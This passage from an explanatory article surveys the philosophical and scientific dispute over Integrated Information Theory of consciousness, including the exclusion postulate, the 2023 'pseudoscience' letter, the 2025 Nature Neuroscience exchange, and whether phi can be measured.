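Mørch thinks GNWT's supporters face the same question, even though they have no postulate about it. Take the global workspace in someone's brain and leave out one neuron. The remaining neurons can still receive signals and broadcast them, so they form a global workspace as well. So do the neurons that remain if one leaves out a different neuron, or any two. If having a global workspace is enough for consciousness, a single head contains an enormous number of conscious systems that share nearly all their parts. (The puzzle comes from the philosopher Peter Unger, who noticed that a cloud minus one molecule of vapour is still a cloud.)

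GNWT's supporters could say that only the largest workspace is conscious, but they would then have their own exclusion rule. They could also accept that there are many overlapping subjects, or deny that there is a definite number to count. *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, by Eric Schwitzgebel and a co-author, takes inspiration from Dennett, who signed the letter, and argues that it might be indeterminate whether a being is one conscious subject or seventeen. Many materialists could accept that, but it contradicts IIT's axiom that experience is definite.

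So GNWT leaves a question open, and none of the possible answers comes from an experiment. But the question matters less to a neuroscientist who works with GNWT, because nearly identical workspaces in one head would produce the same reports and behaviour, and researchers could go on treating them as one. In IIT, the answer determines whether neurons and societies are conscious. In *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, Mørch (2019) replies that the strangeness in those cases comes from panpsychism, and that someone who already accepts conscious neurons shouldn't find it much stranger that they overlap with a conscious brain.

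### Is consciousness intrinsic?

The main subject of the 2019 paper is a problem with any exclusion rule. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, meaning it depends on what a system is like in itself. Surroundings can affect it only by changing the system, as poisonous gas does by damaging the brain. Being the tallest person in a room isn't intrinsic, because someone taller can walk in. Having maximal phi isn't intrinsic either, because a system can lose that status when an overlapping system comes to have higher phi.

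Mørch imagines connecting brains in a grid, whose phi grows slowly as more join. Adding perhaps the trillionth brain raises the grid's phi above that of each brain, and everyone in it instantly loses consciousness, including people whose brains the new one hasn't affected in any way. Tononi told her that noise in the connections would probably prevent this in practice, but it still seems possible in principle.

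A rule that only the largest workspace is conscious has the same consequence, since a workspace can stop being the largest when someone connects more neurons to it. Mørch concludes that almost every theory of consciousness must give up one of three claims: that consciousness is intrinsic, that conscious systems don't overlap, or that consciousness consists of more fundamental properties. A rule that only the smallest workspace is conscious would preserve all three, but then a child's consciousness couldn't grow with its brain.

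This trilemma is slightly worse for IIT than for GNWT. A supporter of GNWT can accept overlap and keep consciousness intrinsic, but dropping Exclusion isn't enough to allow this in IIT, because a system's phi also depends on background conditions outside it.

Mørch suggests that IIT's supporters give up the third claim instead. Her earlier fusion view, on which a larger mind replaces the smaller ones at maximal phi, would let them do so. The new mind is intrinsic even though the condition that produced it isn't. But the view requires fundamental laws of fusion, and Mørch accepts that fusion might be undetectable by physics. This would do little to reassure a critic who thinks IIT's metaphysics is poorly grounded.

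### The case for accepting overlap

Blackmon argues that the fusion view wouldn't keep consciousness intrinsic. He compares part of a conscious brain region with an exact physical duplicate elsewhere that receives the same signals from simple devices. Under Exclusion, the duplicate can be conscious while the original is not, because the original belongs to something with more phi. The original would then be a zombie, physically identical to a conscious thing but without experience. Giving up the claim that consciousness consists of more fundamental properties doesn't change this result.

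Blackmon would rather let conscious systems overlap. He argues that introspection can't rule this out, because if a brain contained many subjects, each would look inward and report finding no others. He also points to the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one side of the brain at a time before surgery. One patient remembered looking at objects and having every word on the tip of the tongue. Blackmon infers that the side still awake had been conscious all along, since it noticed what it had lost.

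A supporter of IIT can say that the conscious system shrank to the waking side and expanded again afterwards. Blackmon objects that this side would have either false memories or memories of what it was like to be a different system. The second possibility isn't so strange, since memories formed by the whole brain could survive in part of it. Both accounts predict that patients will notice the loss, so the test isn't evidence for one over the other.

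### What a successful defence would change

If Mørch's argument works, it shows that at most one of any set of overlapping systems is conscious, but not that it's the one with the most phi. Choosing the largest global workspace instead would fit the argument equally well, and Mørch herself says the argument lends no direct support to the rest of IIT. It also doesn't make it any easier to test whether an idle grid of logic gates is conscious.

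Mørch's argument about overlap could still strengthen the case for using philosophy in a theory of consciousness. In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, she responded to the philosopher Tim Bayne, who had argued that IIT's axioms aren't self-evident. She pointed out that extending a theory beyond responsive people and similar animals takes a principle that experiments can't verify, and that careful reflection on experience is a plausible source of one. The overlap argument would supply such a principle, but the principle wouldn't identify which systems are conscious.

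Dropping the exclusion postulate would also make IIT harder to test in humans, because the theory's prediction about which changes to a brain end consciousness depends on it. Without exclusion, IIT would imply that a brain in dreamless sleep is still conscious, because it still has some phi. IIT's supporters could say that sleepers are dimly conscious and don't remember it, but Mørch finds this somewhat ad hoc, and the claim would be much harder to refute.

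## How did other researchers respond, and where was the dispute left?

Many researchers who defended IIT against the letter were also critics of the theory. That week, Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* collected replies from individuals rather than from a rival group of signatories.

### The replies of autumn 2023

Chalmers wrote that IIT has many problems, but calling it pseudoscience was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". He expected policymakers who heard the charge to conclude that all consciousness research was pseudoscience. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who has worked on related ideas but does not support IIT, called the label "inflammatory" in Scientific American. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and former student of Tononi's, feared a "consciousness winter", a return to the decades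 when scientists could hardly mention the subject.

The signatories had the same fear about IIT itself. Goff pointed out in The Conversation that each side thought the other was endangering the field's reputation. One reader of Daily Nous disagreed with Hoel, arguing that science earns public trust by criticising its own weak theories.

Hoel also disputed the letter's complaint about publicity. In *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he went through the five news reports the letter cited. All five presented the June results as ambiguous. None called IIT "dominant" or "well-established", and the two that used the word "leading" applied it to GNWT as well.

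Brian Odegaard, a psychologist at the University of Florida who signed the letter, was concerned about how IIT had been promoted over many years. In PAC Lab's *Statement on the IIT Letter*, he quoted Koch calling IIT "the only really promising fundamental theory of consciousness" in 2010 and "the only dominant theory we have" in 2017. Odegaard was introducing consciousness researchers to American funding agencies at the time, and wondered what he could honestly tell officials about IIT. The signatories therefore had a reasonable complaint about how some of IIT's supporters had promoted it, but the June articles were poor evidence for that complaint.

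Odegaard placed IIT "right on the edge" of what he could take seriously, because it had led to experiments he valued. He also summarised its main empirical claim much as Mørch does, as a correlation between phenomenal consciousness and maximal phi. But he objected to phi itself, which he thought lacked a sound mathematical definition.

The letter's claim about fetuses rested on a misreading of the paper the signatories cited. Bayne, who co-wrote that paper, explained in The Conversation that it argues the opposite. According to Bayne and his co-author, no major theory, including IIT, implies that consciousness begins before 26 weeks of gestation.

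Bayne accepted that IIT's core is very hard to test, but thought this was true of every theory of consciousness. Any test needs principles that connect the theory to something observable, for example that people who report seeing a face are conscious of it, and a rival can dispute those principles. He wrote that a theory need only generate testable predictions to be scientific. Mudrik similarly told Nature's reporter that her team had falsified one of IIT's predictions. Bayne's standard is too easy to meet, though, because it doesn't require the predictions to depend closely on the theory. An astrologer can predict that people born in March will earn more than people born in June, and the prediction's testability doesn't make astrology a science.

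The signatories cited a more technical argument, known as the unfolding argument, which concerns whether any experiment could test IIT's core. A system has phi only if its parts influence one another in both directions. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output, so its phi is zero. Yet a large enough feedforward network can imitate the outward behaviour of a network with feedback. Both networks would give the same answer if asked whether they were conscious, but IIT implies that at most one of them is, so their answers could not show whether IIT was right.

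Hoel replied in The Intrinsic Perspective that this problem affects IIT's rivals too. He and the mathematician Johannes Kleiner had argued in 2021 that experimenters infer consciousness from behaviour, while theories predict it from what happens inside a system. If someone can change the inside without changing the behaviour, the inference and the prediction will conflict. A machine with no global workspace could in principle give the same reports as a machine with one. Hoel suggested that IIT attracts the objection because it has a formula that critics can apply to strange cases, whereas nobody has stated exactly what counts as a workspace. Researchers might avoid the problem by testing theories only on systems already known to be conscious, such as human brains. This would fit Mørch's proposed tests, which involve people.

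In November 2023 the Blog of the APA published *In defense of scientifically and philosophically (not politically) critiquing neurobiological theories*, in which the philosopher Matthew Owen, whom Koch had supervised as a postdoctoral researcher, examined the letter's reasoning. Owen doubts that IIT is true, but noted that the signatories could have called it unproven instead. He also noticed that they had described the idle logic gates as "not performing any useful computation". This is an objection only if consciousness requires useful computation, a philosophical view that IIT's supporters reject. His observation helps Mørch because it shows the critics relying on a metaphysical assumption in an argument about what is scientific.

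Goff went further than Mørch, arguing that no experiment could give a complete account of consciousness, because science explains what everyone can observe and each of us knows consciousness privately. Signatories such as Dennett would reply that what people say about their experiences is public, and that scientists can explain why they say it. Mørch's argument does not depend on Goff's view of science.

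### The effects on the field

Mudrik had warned in September 2023 that the letter would damage the field's standing. A few weeks later, one of her doctoral students defended a dissertation before an examiner from outside consciousness research. According to Snaprud, the examiner first asked why they were talking about consciousness, since "we've just heard that it's pseudoscience". Chalmers had predicted this inference, though this is only one case of it.

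Mudrik and Lau met at a conference in Tokyo in June 2024, where Lau acknowledged that the letter had a downside. He thought it was still justified, so that young researchers would know what they were getting into. In his view, public agencies had spent so little on consciousness research that the field depended on wealthy private foundations, including Tiny Blue Dot, whose chief scientist is Koch. Researchers therefore had to seek publicity and personal connections. He told Mudrik that the field was "doomed" and that he had resigned as a consciousness researcher to run a brain imaging laboratory in South Korea. He may well be right about the incentives, but his account would apply to any well-publicized theory, however testable.

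By then the group was turning the letter into a journal article, and its members had voted to keep the word "pseudoscience". Renzo Lanfranco, a signatory at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, thought the word should stay in the text but perhaps not in the title. Others still rejected the label. In *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, Ruan and Li (2024) traced much of the criticism to a gap in IIT between its account of autonomous or highly complex systems and its claim that such systems are conscious. They considered these problems "far from being 'pseudoscience'".

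### The exchange in Nature Neuroscience

The article appeared in Nature Neuroscience in March 2025, along with a reply from IIT's supporters and a commentary on the charge. The article's title is a question about what makes a theory of consciousness "unscientific". Later in the text, IIT-Concerned and colleagues use a stronger word, writing that IIT has "hallmarks of pseudoscience".

The argument had changed more than the wording. In 2023 the signatories wanted the label to apply until the whole theory was testable. The article concerns only IIT's core claims, which is a fairer standard, but it describes them as untestable "even in principle". IIT-Concerned and colleagues exempt research inspired by IIT that compares the complexity of brain activity in different states of wakefulness. They call this work uncontroversially scientific, but deny that it tests or supports the core of the theory.

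The article has 103 named authors, 21 fewer than the letter had signatories. Dennett, who had died in 2024, is among them, but Patricia Churchland and Bernard Baars, who had both signed the letter, are not. Baars's absence is notable because he originated the workspace theory from which GNWT developed, but it does not show that he had changed his mind, since being an author of a journal article usually involves more than signing a letter.

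IIT-Concerned and colleagues begin with the axioms, which IIT's supporters have called irrefutable but have also revised. Even if one accepts the axioms, deriving a formula for phi takes further assumptions, and the formula has changed as those assumptions have changed. The 2014 version, for example, compared probabilities using a different mathematical measure from the current one. Scientists often revise their equations, so this is not a serious fault in itself. But nobody has measured phi in a brain, so no such measurement can have guided the revisions.

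The central argument is that phi is very hard to calculate. Calculating it means considering how every component of a system constrains its past and future, at every scale from the quantum level to whole brain regions and from nanoseconds to days. Even a system of ten units that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible states, and a table of the chances of moving from any state to any other has about a million entries. There are 1,023 groups of units that might be the conscious system, and the full set of ten can be divided into separate parts in more than 100,000 ways. With 300 units, there are more possible states than atoms in the observable universe. A brain has billions of neurons, and IIT doesn't assume that neurons are the right units.

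IIT-Concerned and colleagues conclude that calculating phi for a human being is impossible in principle, and that researchers therefore can't use it to identify conscious states. They add that attributing consciousness to an idle grid, where it has no observable effects, is like saying the grid has a soul.

The conclusion is too strong, because a theory that calls for an impossibly long calculation can still be tested if researchers can approximate the answer or derive a prediction without it. Chemists can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for a large molecule, but they can test the theory with approximate solutions. IIT's supporters would need a similar way to test their theory.

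Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues gave the IIT theorists' reply in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025). The 22 authors included Koch, Boly and Hoel, but not Mørch. They present the dispute as a clash between the dominant paradigm, computational functionalism, which explains consciousness by the computations a system performs, and IIT, which starts from consciousness itself. In their view, the attempt to label IIT pseudoscientific exposes a crisis in the dominant paradigm. In passages that Zimmer quotes, they wrote that the letter had "much fervor and little fact" and that the new article added "a philosophy-of-science veneer".

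The idea of two paradigms fits the dispute over logic gates, where Owen noticed that the critics assumed consciousness requires useful computation. It helps much less with the dispute over phi, because someone who rejected functionalism entirely could still object that nobody can calculate the quantity on which the theory depends.

Tononi and colleagues also defend more of IIT as science than Mørch does. They write that the theory accounts for the presence and quality of consciousness in "objective, testable terms", whereas she defends only the correlational claim as testable. Her position is easier to defend because it would still hold if the theory's account of how experiences feel proved untestable.

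The third piece was Gomez-Marin and Seth's *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (2025). They assessed the charge critically and hoped to draw positive lessons for a field that had gained scientific respectability only about three decades earlier. With their title, they reject the insults from both sides. Seth later co-wrote a detailed account of what is wrong with phi.

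### Can anyone measure phi?

That account is the 2026 paper by Barrett and colleagues. They object that the formula gives no definite output for brains, which is a more basic objection than the length of the calculation.

The formula fails, for example, when a researcher records only whether a simplified neuron is firing or silent. A neuron that has just fired needs a moment to recover, so whether a silent neuron can fire next depends on whether it has just fired. The formula uses only the present state, and "silent" doesn't distinguish a neuron that is recovering from one that is ready to fire. Adding a third state, "recovering", wouldn't solve the problem, because IIT requires comparing all possible descriptions of the system, including those that leave this information out.

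Two of the paper's authors had earlier considered a repair in which every possible past history counts as equally likely, but the result doesn't always settle on a stable value as one includes more of the past. The formula also needs a list of states to which it can assign equal probabilities, whereas the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously and has no precise limits.

Barrett and colleagues undermine the comparison with chemistry by pointing out that an approximation needs a definite target and a limit on how far off it might be. Newton's theory gives an approximate path for a rocket, and physicists can use Einstein's theory to work out the size of the error. The perturbational complexity index is instead a proxy for phi, as a country's economic output is a proxy for its standard of living. In simple simulated systems, the same adjustment can also raise one proxy for phi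 and lower another.

Partha Mitra, who co-wrote the 2025 article, had commented under the Daily Nous report that there is no independent measure of how conscious something is with which to check phi. That is a problem for the claim that more phi means more consciousness. Mørch's correlational claim needs less than the full theory, because it concerns only whether consciousness is present, and people's reports can often show that.

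But her claim does require phi to rank overlapping systems. If the formula gives no answer for brains, it can't show that the posterior cortex has more phi than the cortex as a whole, or that this stops being true in deep sleep. So the correlational claim fails as a precise prediction about human brains. That leaves a looser claim that consciousness goes together with brain activity that is both integrated and varied. Barrett and colleagues call theories of this kind "weak IIT", as opposed to "strong IIT", which identifies experience with the quantities in the formula. There is good evidence for the looser claim, and the signatories accept such research as scientific. But the looser claim is not specific to IIT and implies nothing about bacteria or logic gates.

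None of this makes the correlational claim untestable in principle. Barrett and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula so that it depends only on the system's present arrangement, although this would give causation a smaller role. They also want a version for the continuous fields of modern physics. They take no position on whether a successful revision is possible. If someone found one, Mørch's claim would again have a definite meaning for brains, but theorists would still have to show that no other formula fitted the axioms equally well.

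Barrett and colleagues also answer Mørch's argument that exclusion conflicts with the intrinsic nature of consciousness. They suggest that "intrinsic" means only that consciousness doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view, so things outside a system may still affect whether it is conscious. This reading removes the contradiction between the axioms, but it keeps the consequence that troubled Mørch, that someone in her grid of brains could lose consciousness because of a new connection that had no effect on their own brain.

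### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

The Cogitate results, published in April 2025, changed few minds. Joel Snyder, one of the 2025 article's lead authors, told Zimmer that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Lau didn't think the results had "done anything to the theories". Seth called the study "a tremendous piece of work" and was glad it had found shortcomings in both theories.

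In *No Support Beyond Reach* (November 2026), Chis-Ciure partly supported the signatories' complaint about that experiment. He objects that theorists can count a successful prediction as support for their whole theory but blame a failed one on the measurements. He proposes that a success should support only the claims that a failure would have counted against.

Within a fixed statistical model, if finding a result would favour one theory over another, not finding it must favour the other, because the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one under each theory. Suppose that sustained synchrony in the posterior cortex has an 80% chance if IIT is true and a 50% chance if a rival theory is true. Finding the synchrony would favour IIT by 8 to 5. Failing to find it would have a 20% chance under IIT and a 50% chance under the rival, so it would favour the rival by 5 to 2. A theorist who refuses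 to count the failure against IIT's core therefore should not count a success in its favour.

Chis-Ciure applies this to Cogitate's prediction about synchrony. The organisers had not said in advance which parts of a theory a success would support, although neither theory's core was under test. The signatories were therefore right that a success would not have confirmed the core of IIT, but the same was true of GNWT. Chis-Ciure proposes that researchers state before an experiment what each possible result would count for and against.

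Mørch's claim would be hard to test on these terms while phi remains undefined for brains. Researchers would have to use a proxy, and if the prediction failed, IIT's supporters could blame the proxy. The supporters would need to agree beforehand that some result would count against the link between consciousness and maximal phi.

Another experiment doesn't require calculating phi. If silent neurons contribute to experience, as IIT implies, disabling them should change what a person experiences even if brain activity stays the same. The INTREPID project, an adversarial collaboration, set out to test this. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* said results were expected soon, but in 2026 Barrett and colleagues still described it as a test that the researchers hoped to carry out. They regard it as a test of one of IIT's core claims, which is further evidence against calling the whole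 core untestable in principle. The test would be imperfect because neurons that count as inactive still fire a little, so disabling them also changes the brain's activity. A positive result also wouldn't establish Mørch's correlation, because it would show that silent neurons affect experience without showing that the conscious system is the one with the most phi.
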